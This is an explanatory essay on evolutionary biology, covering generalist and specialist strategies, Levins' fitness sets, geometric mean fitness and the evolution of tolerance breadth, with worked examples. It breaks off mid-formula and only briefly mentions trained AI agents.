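# Generalist and specialist strategies in fluctuating environments, and what they suggest about trained agents

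## How environments vary and how organisms can respond

Evolutionary biologists distinguish generalists, which do tolerably well across many environments, from specialists, which do very well in a narrow range of environments and poorly outside it. The brown rat, which eats nearly anything, is a generalist, and the koala, which eats eucalyptus leaves, is a specialist. The terms also apply to two strains of the same virus or two genetic variants of the same weed.

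Specialists persist even though natural environments vary all the time, which might seem to favour generalists. In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins reasoned from this that adapting to several environments must have some disadvantage, as Visher and Boots (2020) summarise in *The problem of mediocre generalists*. Much of the later theory is about when environmental change favours generalists despite that disadvantage. The question now also comes up for artificial agents, programs that learn how to act through training, because their designers often vary the training settings on purpose. Whether the biological answer holds for them depends on how far training resembles reproduction and natural selection.

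### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

An organism's genotype is the set of genes it carries. Its phenotype is the set of traits those genes produce under the conditions it lives in, such as its size, coat thickness or behavior. One genotype can produce several phenotypes, which matters when conditions change.

Orr (2009), in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*, notes that biologists have used "fitness" to mean subtly different things. One is absolute fitness, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define as the expected number of surviving offspring an individual leaves over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares types with each other, usually on a scale that sets the common type at 1. The two are easy to confuse. If the common type leaves 0.8 offspring per head and a rare type leaves 0.9, the rare type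 has a relative fitness of 1.125, but both types will go extinct if these rates persist.

Absolute fitness is defined by the offspring an organism can expect to have. If it were defined by the offspring the organism actually had, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal may, through bad luck, never breed, just as a fragile glass may never break.

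When all members of a type live through the same conditions, the useful quantity is the type's growth factor, the number by which its population multiplies in one generation. A growth factor of 2 doubles the population, and one of 0.5 halves it.

### Kinds of variation

Environments can differ in space, as when one patch of ground is wet and the next is dry, or in time, as when the same patch is wet one year and dry the next. They also differ in how much of this variation an individual lives through. Levins called an environment fine-grained if an individual meets the whole range of conditions in its lifetime, and coarse-grained if it meets one condition while its offspring may meet another. The same weather can be fine-grained for an oak, which lives through many droughts and wet years, and coarse-grained for an annual plant, which lives for only one year.

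Speed, too, is relative to the organism. A bacterium that divides once a day passes through 365 generations in a year, so winter comes on slowly by its standards. For an elephant the seasons flicker past dozens of times in a generation. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, put this into a simulation model in which the environment (they use temperature) follows the equation

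E = A · sin(2πt / LR) + B · ε

Here t is time, L is the length of a life, and R is the number of generations that fit into one full cycle of the environment. The sine wave is the regular part of the variation, which they liken to climate, and the random term ε is the irregular part, which they liken to weather. A and B set how much each part contributes. A small R means fast change, and a very large R means change so slow that it looks like a steady drift in one direction.

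They treat predictability separately. In their model, an individual receives a cue before conditions change, and predictability is the correlation between the cue and the temperature that follows. It is 1 if the cue is perfect and 0 if the cue is worthless. Day length is a good real-world cue in temperate regions because it changes with the seasons.

An organism can predict even completely irregular changes in its environment if it gets reliable advance warning. Without a cue to where it is in a cycle, it cannot predict what comes next, even if the cycle is perfectly regular. Botero and colleagues compared purely random variation with a fast, regular wave. In both cases, organisms evolved to adjust to conditions if the cue was perfect but not if it was useless, so the pattern of variation mattered less than whether the individual could anticipate it.

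### Four responses

Biologists describe four main ways in which organisms cope with all this.

- **Broad tolerance:** each individual has a single phenotype that works acceptably across the conditions it is likely to meet.
- **Bet-hedging:** a genotype has lower average fitness than it could have, but its fitness varies less from one generation to the next, for instance because its offspring come in several forms at random.
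- **Phenotypic plasticity:** one genotype produces different phenotypes in response to cues, as when some zooplankton grow protective armour under threat from predators, an example in *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms*.
- **Adaptive tracking:** the population changes genetically over the generations, following the environment.

Only adaptive tracking requires genetic change. Useful mutations have to appear and spread, so the population tends to lag behind the conditions it is adapting to, as it did in Botero and colleagues' simulations.

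*Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) describes two ways of being a generalist, one for individuals and one for genotypes. For example, a plant's seeds might grow into drought-resistant seedlings half the time and into fast-growing seedlings that need more water the other half. Each seedling is a specialist, but the genotype is a generalist because it persists through both wet and dry years, with some of its seedlings surviving in each.

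### Why growth multiplies

Comparing these strategies requires averaging good and bad years, but the arithmetic mean gives the wrong answer. Stearns (2000) explains in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)* that this is because reproductive success multiplies from one generation to the next. If someone has two children and each of them has three, there are six grandchildren, not five.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the growth factors divided by their number. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n growth factors. It is the constant growth factor that would have brought the population to the same size as the varying ones.

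Stearns compares two series of growth factors, one alternating between 2 and 3, the other between 1 and 4. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, but their geometric means are about 2.45 and 2.0. After six generations, one founder of the steadier type has 216 descendants, compared with 64 for the more variable type. The variable type falls behind because its good generations don't make up for its bad ones. Rising from 2.5 to 4 multiplies a generation's output by 1.6, while falling from 2.5 to 1 divides it by 2.5. In the extreme case, a single growth factor of zero makes the whole product zero, however high the other factors are.

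A handy approximation shows how much variability costs:

geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

For the series that alternates between 1 and 4, the variance is 2.25 and the formula gives 2.05, close to the true value of 2.0. A type can therefore raise its long-run growth either by doing better on average or by varying less.

Stearns traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a merchant in St Petersburg with goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who wanted to maximize the arithmetic mean of his possible fortunes would never insure. Bernoulli used the geometric mean instead, and found that the merchant should insure unless he had at least about 5,043 rubles of other wealth to absorb a loss.

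When environmental states occur with known probabilities, each growth factor enters the geometric mean in proportion to how often its state comes up. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, write this as

G = X(1)^p(1) × X(2)^p(2) × …

where X(i) is the type's growth factor in state i and p(i) is the probability of that state. The argument for using G is short. Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors into a sum. If the years are independent draws from the same distribution, the law of large numbers makes the average of those logarithms settle down to its expected value, and that value is the logarithm of G. In the long run, then, the type with the higher G comes to dominate the population. The simplest version of the model assumes a large population of asexual organisms whose generations do not overlap and whose growth crowding does not slow.

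### Wet years and dry years

A small example makes the contest between specialist and generalist concrete. Suppose that a plain has wet years and dry years, equally likely, and that one year tells nothing about the next. Three types of annual plant live there. (The numbers are invented, but Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, analyse a published model of much the same form, with one specialist for good years and one for bad years.)

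| Type | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet specialist | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Dry specialist | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A wet year doubles the wet specialist's population and a dry year halves it, so one of each leaves the population unchanged. Each specialist has a higher arithmetic mean than the generalist, 1.25 against 1.2, but a lower geometric mean, which for a specialist is the square root of 2.0 × 0.5, or 1.

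Ten typical years contain five of each kind. Starting from 100 plants of each type, one such decade looks like this:

| Year | Weather | Wet specialist | Dry specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 200 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | Wet | 400 | 25 | 144 |
| 3 | Dry | 200 | 50 | 173 |
| 4 | Wet | 400 | 25 | 207 |
| 5 | Dry | 200 | 50 | 249 |
| 6 | Dry | 100 | 100 | 299 |
| 7 | Dry | 50 | 200 | 358 |
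| 8 | Wet | 100 | 100 | 430 |
| 9 | Wet | 200 | 50 | 516 |
| 10 | Dry | 100 | 100 | 619 |

After four years, the wet specialist has nearly twice the generalist's numbers. By the tenth year, it is back to its starting population, while the generalist has grown sixfold. Reordering the years would change the populations along the way but not the final ones, because the yearly growth factors multiply to the same product in any order.

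But the wet specialist's *expected* population after ten years is 931 (100 × 1.25¹⁰), well above the generalist's 619. Most of that average comes from unusually wet decades. Ten wet years in a row, for example, would turn 100 plants into 102,400. The wet specialist finishes ahead of the generalist only if at least seven of the ten years are wet, which happens about 17 percent of the time. Over a hundred years, it needs at least 64 wet years, and the chance of that is roughly 0.3 percent, even though its expected population stays above the generalist's throughout.

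Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, pointed out that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes nearly certain. For example, a population might multiply by 1.1 in nine years out of ten and by 0.3 in the other. Its arithmetic mean growth factor is 1.02, so its expected size grows, but its geometric mean is about 0.97, so the population shrinks in the long run.

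The geometric mean also has limits. Crowding eventually stops any real plant from multiplying by 1.2 every year. Autzen and Okasha add that in small populations, the probability that a rare variant takes over can be a better guide to which type succeeds, and that the geometric mean doesn't show how long success takes. Stearns reports that a riskier type can stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations when bad years are rare enough. The geometric mean also doesn't measure how likely a population is to survive. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that all had a geometric mean of 0.95 but differed in how much their growth varied. A larger share survived 100 generations where growth varied more, presumably because a declining population needs a run of good luck to last that long.

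The generalist's advantage also depends on conditions varying over time rather than across space. Suppose half the plain is always wet and half always dry, and every plant's seeds scatter evenly over both halves in each generation. Each year, half of the wet specialist's seeds land where the growth factor is 2.0 and half where it is 0.5. The two halves add within the year, so the population multiplies by 1.25 every year. If crowding doesn't limit growth in either half, the specialist is certain to reach 931 plants after ten years, while the generalist reaches 619, as before.

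## Levins' fitness sets and the shape of the trade-off

On the plain of wet and dry years, the generalist won with a growth factor of 1.2. The example doesn't show why the factor was 1.2 rather than 1.0 or 1.5, or whether another kind of plant could have done better. Richard Levins devised a graphical method for such questions in a 1962 paper and returned to it in his book *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968). The answers depend on how much a generalist gives up in each environment and on how the two environments alternate.

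### Drawing the fitness set

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, briefly explains the method. He assumes that each phenotype has one environment that suits it best and its fitness falls as conditions move away from that optimum. For simplicity, he also assumes that all phenotypes have equally high peaks and lose fitness at the same rate on either side, so they differ only in where the peak lies.

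With two environments, each phenotype has a fitness W1 in environment 1 and W2 in environment 2, so it can be plotted as the point (W1, W2). The points for all the phenotypes the organism could have make up the fitness set.

We can ignore most of the set, because a phenotype that does worse than another in both environments is never the better choice. The remaining phenotypes lie on the outer boundary, which runs from the specialist in environment 1 at the lower right to the specialist in environment 2 at the upper left. Along this boundary, any gain in one environment comes with a loss in the other. Biologists also call the boundary the trade-off curve or the Pareto front.

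A population can also contain more than one phenotype. In each environment, the fitness of a mixture of two phenotypes is the average of their fitnesses, weighted by their proportions, so its point lies on the straight line between theirs. If the boundary of the set bulges outward, these lines run inside the set, and a single phenotype can match any mixture. If the boundary bends inward, the lines run outside the set, and mixtures reach combinations of W1 and W2 that no single phenotype can.

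The shape of the boundary depends on how far apart the environments are compared with the range that one individual tolerates. In an invented example, a plant has a fitness of 1 at its best temperature, and its fitness falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the two environments are 5 degrees apart, a plant with its optimum halfway between them has a fitness of 0.88 in both. A specialist has 1 in its own environment and 0.61 in the other, an average of 0.80. If the environments are 15 degrees apart, the halfway plant has a fitness of only 0.32 in each, while a specialist averages 0.51. With these curves, the whole boundary bulges outward when the environments are less than 10 degrees apart. Beyond that, a dent appears in the middle and deepens as the gap widens.

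### Adding the adaptive function

The fitness set contains the possible combinations of W1 and W2. Finding the best population also requires a rule for combining W1 and W2 into one number. Levins called this rule the adaptive function. Let p be the share of environment 1 and 1 − p the share of environment 2.

Under fine grain, an individual's gains and losses average out within its own life:

fine grain: p·W1 + (1 − p)·W2

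When conditions change from one generation to the next, the function is the geometric mean:

coarse grain in time: W1^p × W2^(1 − p)

Levins admits that his 1962 paper did not separate fine from coarse grain and used the sum for all variation in space. The sum is right for some coarse-grained cases, such as the plain that was half wet and half dry, where both conditions occurred in every generation. Under fine grain, it is right only if good spells make up for bad ones within a lifetime, which they can't do for a plant that a single dry week can kill.

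Either function gives a value to every point on the graph, and joining points of equal value produces contours, as on a map. The contours of the sum are parallel straight lines that get steeper as p rises, while those of the product are curves that bow toward the origin. The best population is at the point where the fitness set, including the mixtures, touches the highest contour it can reach.

### What each shape favours

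If the boundary bulges outward, the highest contour touches it at a single point, usually between the two ends. The best population then consists of one generalist phenotype, whether the grain is fine or coarse. As environment 1 becomes more common, the point of contact moves toward the specialist in that environment, so the best generalist becomes better suited to it.

If the boundary bends inward, the grain matters a great deal. Under fine grain, a straight contour moved in from the upper right hits one of the two ends first, so the best population is a single specialist, normally the one suited to the more common environment. A small change in p can switch the optimum directly from one specialist to the other. But Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004), in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, note that a population changing by small steps can get stuck at the worse end, because it would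 have to pass through less fit phenotypes to reach the better one.

The contours of the product, by contrast, are curved, so they can touch the straight line joining the two ends at a point between them. Points on that line represent mixtures, so when change over time is coarse-grained, the best population is a mixture of specialists.

For the plants on the wet and dry plain, the wet specialist sits at (2.0, 0.5) on the graph and the dry specialist at (0.5, 2.0). The midpoint of the line between them is (1.25, 1.25). A generalist with 1.2 in both conditions falls just inside the line, so the boundary bends inward. A generalist with 1.4 falls outside it, so the boundary bulges outward. In the fine-grained version, each growing season has equal numbers of wet and dry spells. In the coarse-grained version, whole years are wet or dry, as before.

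| Population | Fine grain | Coarse grain in time |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 50:50 mixture of specialists | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Generalist at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generalist at 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A generalist with a fitness of 1.2 loses to a specialist under fine grain and to the mixture under coarse grain, but one with a fitness of 1.4 wins under both. In the earlier example, the generalist won at 1.2 only because no mixture was competing. The mixture multiplies by 1.25 every year because half of its plants always suit the weather.

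The graph identifies the best mixture but not how a population could maintain it. The mixture keeps its proportions only if one genotype produces both kinds of seed in every generation. Two specialists that breed separately would not stay at equal numbers, and each would fall behind even the poorer generalist.

These results change when wet and dry conditions are not equally common. Under fine grain, the wet specialist beats even the generalist at 1.4 once wet spells fill more than 60 percent of the season. Under coarse grain, with the generalist at 1.2, wet specialists alone do better than the mixture once more than 80 percent of years are wet.

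Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he checked his conclusions against two other models so that they would not rest on one. The first has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. Under fine grain, the population does best by putting all its fitness into the most common environment. When conditions change over time, it does best by spreading its fitness in proportion to how often each environment occurs. The second model adds one gene with two variants, which limits the mixtures that a sexual population can form. A coarse-grained environment still favours a mixture in this model if it is varied enough. From all three models, Levins concluded that uncertain conditions broaden the range of environments a population can use, while diverse but reliable conditions lead to specialisation.

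### Convex and concave

Authors use different terms for the same trade-off shape. Levins calls a fitness set convex when its boundary bulges outward. Rueffler and colleagues describe the boundary curve rather than the set, and call it concave, the usual mathematical term for a curve with a negative second derivative. Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis (2004), in *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists*, also describe the curve but call it convex.

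"Weak" and "strong" are safer words. A weak trade-off bulges outward and a strong one bends inward, and both of the 2004 papers use the terms in this sense. Egas and colleagues write the trade-off as

e1^(1/s) + e2^(1/s) = 1

where e1 and e2 are an organism's efficiencies in two habitats, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the trade-off. A generalist that is equally good in both habitats has an efficiency of (1/2)^s in each. That comes to 0.71 when s is 0.5, exactly 0.5 when s is 1, and 0.25 when s is 2. The trade-off is weak below s = 1 and strong above it. In models of parasites with two kinds of host, as Visher and Boots report, specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on either host as the specialist, which is the same dividing line.

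### Bacteria in search of food

Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, drew fitness sets for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Chemotaxis is movement along a chemical gradient, for example toward food. The cell swims in straight runs between tumbles that turn it in a new direction, and it tumbles less when it senses the concentration rising. Genetically identical cells differ in how often they tumble and how long they keep responding to a change in concentration.

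The researchers built a computer model of the cell, fitted it to laboratory measurements, and simulated thousands of swims for each combination of these two traits. In one task, a drop of nutrient appeared at some distance from the cell and spread out, and the cell's score was the amount it collected in a limited time. When the drop was 0.2 millimetres away, the best cells tumbled a lot and responded briefly, which kept them close to the food. The best cells for a drop 1 millimetre away made longer runs and responded for longer, which helped them follow a faint signal.

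Frankel and colleagues then plotted each combination's score near the source against its score far from it. When the two distances were similar, the boundary bulged outward. As the gap between them grew, the boundary bent inward, as we would expect from Levins' argument about tolerance. Shortening the search made the trade-off stronger. A second task, in which cells had to reach a site they could colonise, gave the same pattern.

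Their most useful finding is that a trade-off can have a different shape in fitness than in performance. Suppose two specialists each collect 10 units of food from their preferred source and 2 from the other, while a generalist collects 6 from each. Plotted by performance, the three types lie on a straight line. If a cell needs 5 units to survive, the generalist survives at both sources and each specialist at only one, so the fitness boundary bulges outward. If a cell needs 8 units, the generalist starves at both and the boundary bends inward. The simulations showed the same effect with smoother survival rules. A nearly neutral trade-off in performance became a weak trade-off in fitness under lenient selection and a strong one under strict selection. A biologist who measures only performance can therefore get the shape of the fitness set wrong.

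The cells were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about the conditions *E. coli* encounters in nature. Even with a strong trade-off, Levins' reasoning implies that a mixture of swimming styles would be the best strategy only if the distance to food varied from one generation to the next for the whole population. If some cells were near food and others far from it in every generation, the population's fitness would be a sum over the two conditions, and a single specialist could do at least as well as a mixture.

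### Competition changes the contours

Levins' contours stay fixed while the population evolves. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, object that this leaves out frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. They consider such selection the rule in nature. One example they give is the side-blotched lizard, which has three mating strategies. Territorial lizards beat mate-guarders where mate-guarders are common, mate-guarders beat sneakers where sneakers are common, and sneakers beat territorial lizards where territorial lizards are common. No contour map can rank the three, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other.

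Ordinary crowding can cause the same trouble. Suppose that 70 percent of the plain is always wet and 30 percent always dry, that seeds scatter evenly, and that each hectare has room for a fixed number of adult plants. By Levins' sum, the wet specialist scores 1.55 and the dry specialist 0.95, so the wet specialist should take over completely. But a few dry specialists in a population of wet ones would do a quarter as well as their neighbours on wet ground and four times as well on dry ground, so their share of the population would grow by a factor of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.375, in a generation. As they spread, they compete more with each other on the dry ground, and their advantage shrinks. The population settles at one dry specialist for every five wet ones.

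Brown and Pavlovic (1992), in *Evolution in heterogeneous environments*, restated Levins' problem using evolutionary game theory. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a phenotype or set of phenotypes that no rare newcomer can invade, rather than the phenotype with the highest fitness. They defined grain spatially, so an environment is fine-grained when migration between habitats is frequent and coarse-grained when it is rare. As the grain coarsens, the stable outcome changes from one generalist species to several species that increasingly specialise on different habitats. How rare migration has to be for this to happen depends on the organisms' ecology.

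Brown and Pavlovic also showed how a generalist population can split into two specialists. On a fixed fitness landscape, a population would have to cross a valley of poor phenotypes to reach a second peak. But when fitness depends on what others are doing, the landscape shifts as the population evolves, and selection can lead the population to the bottom of a valley. Variants on either side then do better than the common type, so the population can divide.

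Rueffler and colleagues kept Levins' graph and replaced the contours. For each established population, they draw an invasion boundary, a line that separates the phenotypes that would increase when rare from those that would die out. The line moves whenever the population evolves. An intermediate phenotype can then be one of four things:

- a point that populations approach and stay at,
- a point that they approach and then split,
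- a point that would be stable but that they never approach,
- a point that they move away from.

The shape of the trade-off still matters a lot in this version. If the invasion boundaries are straight, a population never splits under a weak trade-off and a generalist is never stable under a strong one. Curved boundaries can allow a split even under a weak trade-off, but according to Rueffler and colleagues, environmental fluctuations usually curve them in the opposite direction, which makes a split less likely. Kisdi (2001) also argued that whether a two-habitat model has a stable strategy depends on the curvature of the trade-off.

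What the trade-off affects also matters. Egas and colleagues modelled two habitats whose carrying capacities (the number of individuals each can support) fluctuate independently. Individuals choose between the habitats with varying accuracy. Earlier work had suggested that two specialists and a generalist could easily coexist in such a setting. Egas and colleagues confirmed this for a trade-off that affects only carrying capacity, but the range of conditions that allowed coexistence was much narrower when the trade-off also affected growth rate.

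Habitat choice explains the difference. If the trade-off affects only carrying capacity, an extreme specialist in the wrong habitat dies at once, so the habitats differ enough for even a poor chooser to end up in the right one. If the trade-off also reduces growth rate, the wrong habitat is, surprisingly, less deadly in the model. Inaccurate choosers then spend time there and often cannot invade a population of generalists. Even where all three types could coexist, evolution by small steps seldom brought them together. In most cases, one type would have to arrive from elsewhere or through a large mutation.

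Levins claimed less than his critics sometimes suppose. He said that populations will differ from each other in the direction of their optima, not that evolution establishes the best population. His method is also defensible when crowding affects every phenotype equally, since Dieckmann and Ferrière accept that evolution maximises something in that case. The wet and dry years can meet this condition, because all the plants share the same weather and could share the same crowding. The fixed contours are much less reliable for habitats that lie side by side, with separate competition in each.

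### The missing measurements

The method also needs the shape of the trade-off, and most theorists assume one. In 2004, Rueffler and colleagues knew of no study that had measured this shape in detail for a life-history trade-off, such as one between survival and reproduction, in any organism. They did find the data on body form in crossbills and sticklebacks promising.

Visher and Boots describe later work on yeast that found a front between metabolic functions, with many strains well short of it. A strain short of the front can improve in both environments at once. This may be part of the reason measurements of how well viruses do on different hosts show every kind of relationship, from negative to positive. The explanation is reasonable but a little too convenient, because whenever a trade-off fails to show up, one can suppose that the organisms haven't reached the front yet. Settling the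 matter requires independent evidence of where the front lies.

The front can also move. Rueffler and colleagues point out that selection favours any mutation that improves both traits, which weakens the trade-off. A strong trade-off can therefore last only if something about the organism prevents such mutations. The environments can change too. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, use fitness sets to study an organism that moves between two environments while one of them changes over the long term.

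Levins openly traded precision for generality. His predictions are inequalities, which give the direction in which populations should differ but not the size of the difference. Some can be tested without mapping the whole front. For instance, if two environments become more different while everything else stays the same, specialists or mixtures should at some point replace single generalists.

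## How broad a tolerance should evolve

Levins let phenotypes differ in where their fitness peaked but assumed that they all tolerated an equally wide range of conditions. With a continuous variable such as temperature, the width of that range can evolve too, so we can ask how wide it should be. Lynch and Gabriel (1987), in *Environmental Tolerance*, gave an answer that can be derived in a few lines and depends on what an organism gives up to tolerate a wider range and on how the effects of good and bad periods combine over its lifetime.

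### The tolerance curve

A tolerance curve is a genotype's fitness plotted against an environmental variable. Lynch and Gabriel use a bell curve:

w(x) = (1 / √(2πV)) · exp(−(x − g)² / 2V)

Here x is the temperature, g is the genotype's optimum and V is the variance of the curve. The breadth is √V, in degrees. Fitness falls to 61 percent of its peak one breadth away from the optimum. Lynch and Gabriel chose this shape because extreme conditions usually kill and fitness usually peaks at a single point in between.

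The area under the curve is always 1, so a genotype that doubles its breadth halves its peak. This is the model's version of the trade-off between two environments.

The model describes asexual organisms, partly because it is easy to test only in them. A biologist can measure an individual's fitness only once, so tracing a genotype's fitness curve requires rearing many copies of it at different temperatures.

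### The best breadth when conditions change over time

Suppose that the whole population experiences the same temperature at any moment. Measure temperature as a departure from its long-run average, and let T be its variance over time. The best optimum is then the average itself, so g = 0. The logarithm of fitness at temperature x is a constant minus ½ ln V minus x²/(2V). Over time x² averages T, which gives the logarithm of geometric mean fitness:

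ln G = constant − ½ ln V − T/(2V)

The term with ln V is the cost of a lower peak, and the last term is the cost of temperatures far from the optimum, which is greatest for narrow curves. At the best breadth, the slope is zero:

−1/(2V) + T/(2V²) = 0, so V = T

The breadth should equal the standard deviation of the temperature. If that is 4 degrees, genotypes of different breadths compare as follows, with the best one set at 1:

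| Breadth (degrees) | Peak fitness | Geometric mean fitness | Relative numbers after ten typical generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

A tolerance that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too broad. Halving the optimal breadth reduces fitness by 55 percent per generation, while doubling it reduces fitness by 27 percent.

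The narrowest genotype in the table does better than the best one overall whenever the temperature is within 2.7 degrees of average, which happens in about half of all generations if temperatures follow a bell curve. But at 8 degrees from average, it is about 200 times less fit.

As with the wet and dry years, the order of warm and cold periods makes no difference. It also doesn't matter whether the temperature changes within a lifetime or between generations, because Lynch and Gabriel multiply fitness in both cases. They give the example of survival, where the chance of living through a year is the product of the chances of living through each day.

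### Variation in space

Variation in space has a different effect from variation over time, because individuals in different places contribute to the population at the same time. Let S be the variance in temperature among the places where individuals live. If conditions stay constant, a genotype's average fitness is proportional to 1/√(V + S), which increases as V shrinks. Variation in space alone therefore favours specialists, although it slows their spread. A genotype with a breadth of 2 degrees has twice the fitness of one with a breadth of 4 if every place is at the optimum, but only 1.26 times the fitness if S is 16.

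The results are less obvious when the environment varies in both space and time. The table below uses Lynch and Gabriel's formula to calculate the best breadth when the variance over time is 16 and all of it falls either between generations or within them.

| Variance in space | Best breadth, change between generations | Best breadth, change within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
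| 12 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 16 | as narrow as possible | 5.1 |

In the middle column, places that differ in temperature act as refuges. Even in an extreme generation, some individuals live where conditions suit them, so the genotype survives without needing a broad tolerance. The column follows the rule that V + S should equal the variance between generations.

Refuges don't help in the same way if each place has its own hot and cold spells within an individual's lifetime, because every individual has to survive them. Tolerance even becomes slightly broader, because individuals scattered over many places seldom perform at their peak anyway, so they lose less when the peak is lower.

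Lynch and Gabriel connect these results to Levins' idea of grain. When the grain is fine, an individual experiences spatial variation within its lifetime, which favours a broad tolerance. Levins, however, had found that fine grain favours a single specialist when the trade-off is strong. The results conflict because Levins added an individual's gains and losses, whereas Lynch and Gabriel multiply them.

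Differences among individuals can also substitute for individual breadth. Members of a clone may develop slightly different optima by chance, which makes the clone's curve broader than any individual's. If the best total variance is 16 and individuals' optima have a variance of 7, each individual needs a variance of only 9, or a breadth of 3 degrees instead of 4. Random variation in breadth, however, narrows the clone's curve.

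### When performance adds up within a lifetime

In G. W. Gilchrist's 1995 model, performance adds up over a lifetime. This favours specialists, but generalists evolve when most of the environmental variation falls between generations instead of within them. Buckley, Schoville and Williams contrast this model with Lynch and Gabriel's in *Shifts in the relative fitness contributions of fecundity and survival*.

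Suppose an insect lives through a cool week and a warm week. A specialist gathers enough food for 10 eggs in the warm week and none in the cool one, while a generalist gathers enough for 4 in each. The specialist lays 10 eggs and the generalist lays 8. But suppose the weeks affect survival instead. A specialist with a 90 percent chance of surviving one week and a 10 percent chance of surviving the other survives both 9 percent of the time, while a generalist with a 50 percent chance in each survives both 25 percent of the time.

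Lynch and Gabriel's bell curve gives the same pattern if performance is added within a lifetime but still multiplied across generations. Adding over the weeks of a life has the same effect as adding over places, so variance within a lifetime replaces S and the middle column of the last table applies. With a variance of 16 between generations and none within them, the best breadth is 4 degrees. If the variance within a lifetime is also 16, the best genotype is as narrow as possible, even though the environment is more variable.

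Real organisms do both. According to Buckley and colleagues, fecundity mostly depends on energy gained over a long period, so it adds up, while survival often depends on short extremes. Which matters more may vary by location. In their analysis of warming experiments on plants, warming raised fecundity at high elevations and tended to lower survival at low ones, though the survival trend could have been due to chance (P = 0.08). If the difference is real, similar temperature swings could select for different breadths of tolerance at different elevations on the same mountain.

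Generation time also matters. Amarasekare and Johnson (2017) credit Gilchrist with showing that larger seasonal fluctuations can select for a wider temperature response. This is easiest to reconcile with his case for specialists if the organisms are short-lived. When an insect has several generations a year, different generations live through summer and winter. A tree lives through many summers and winters, so the food it makes in a good summer can offset a poor one.

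### Adding competition

Unlike the models so far, the one in *Environmental Stochasticity Drives Adaptation to Cooler Thermal Optima in Competition* (Suleiman, Landi and Hui, 2026) lets a genotype's fitness at a given temperature depend on its rivals. The animals are cold-blooded, and their ability to compete, for example through speed or aggression, has a tolerance curve with a fixed area. Growth rate and the number of animals the environment can support also vary with temperature, but in the same way for all the animals. Rare mutants with slightly different curves appear, and any that can increase in number replace the common type, until no mutant can do so.

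At a constant temperature, the curve narrows almost to a spike at that temperature. When the temperature follows a regular wave, the curve widens and its peak moves below the average temperature. Random noise widens it further. Suleiman and colleagues conclude that periodic change with little noise favours specialists and that random change favours generalists.

The pattern in their published examples is more complicated. The breadths below are standard deviations on a temperature scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the variances they report for strong waves of three lengths.

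| Length of one wave (time steps) | Breadth without noise | Breadth with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.086 |

Noise broadens the curve by 12 to 25 percent. But the slowest wave without noise produces a broader curve than the fastest wave with noise, so specialization here is a matter of degree and depends on more than regularity.

Noise in this model also makes the temperature more variable overall. The animals receive no cues, so they couldn't prepare for a regular wave. The extra breadth may therefore come from the greater variance, as it would in Lynch and Gabriel's model, and not from unpredictability. A fairer test would hold the variance constant while changing how regular the wave is. Suleiman and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment on *E. coli* with the opposite result, in which generalists evolved under periodic change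 and specialists under random change.

The shift toward the cold probably comes from crowding. In the strong waves, the environment supports about 55 times as many animals at the warmest point as at the coldest. When the temperature drops, far more animals are left over from warmer times than the environment can support, so competing well matters most in the cold. Under strong noise, some curves peak at the lowest possible temperature. Suleiman and colleagues call these cold specialists, although the curves are among the broadest by standard deviation.

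### If breadth costs less

All three models assume that breadth has a disadvantage, and Lynch and Gabriel admit that a fixed area is "not totally realistic." They consider mutations that raise fitness by the same factor at every temperature. A genotype with a breadth of 8 degrees, twice the best value in the earlier example, could displace the genotype with the best breadth if such a mutation raised its whole curve by more than 37 percent. If these mutations are common, natural populations may often look poorly adapted in breadth because they improved in some other way.

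Widening itself might also cost less than the model assumes. To see what follows, let the peak be proportional to V^(−c/2). With c = 1, this is Lynch and Gabriel's fixed area, and with c = 0, breadth is free. The formula for geometric mean fitness becomes

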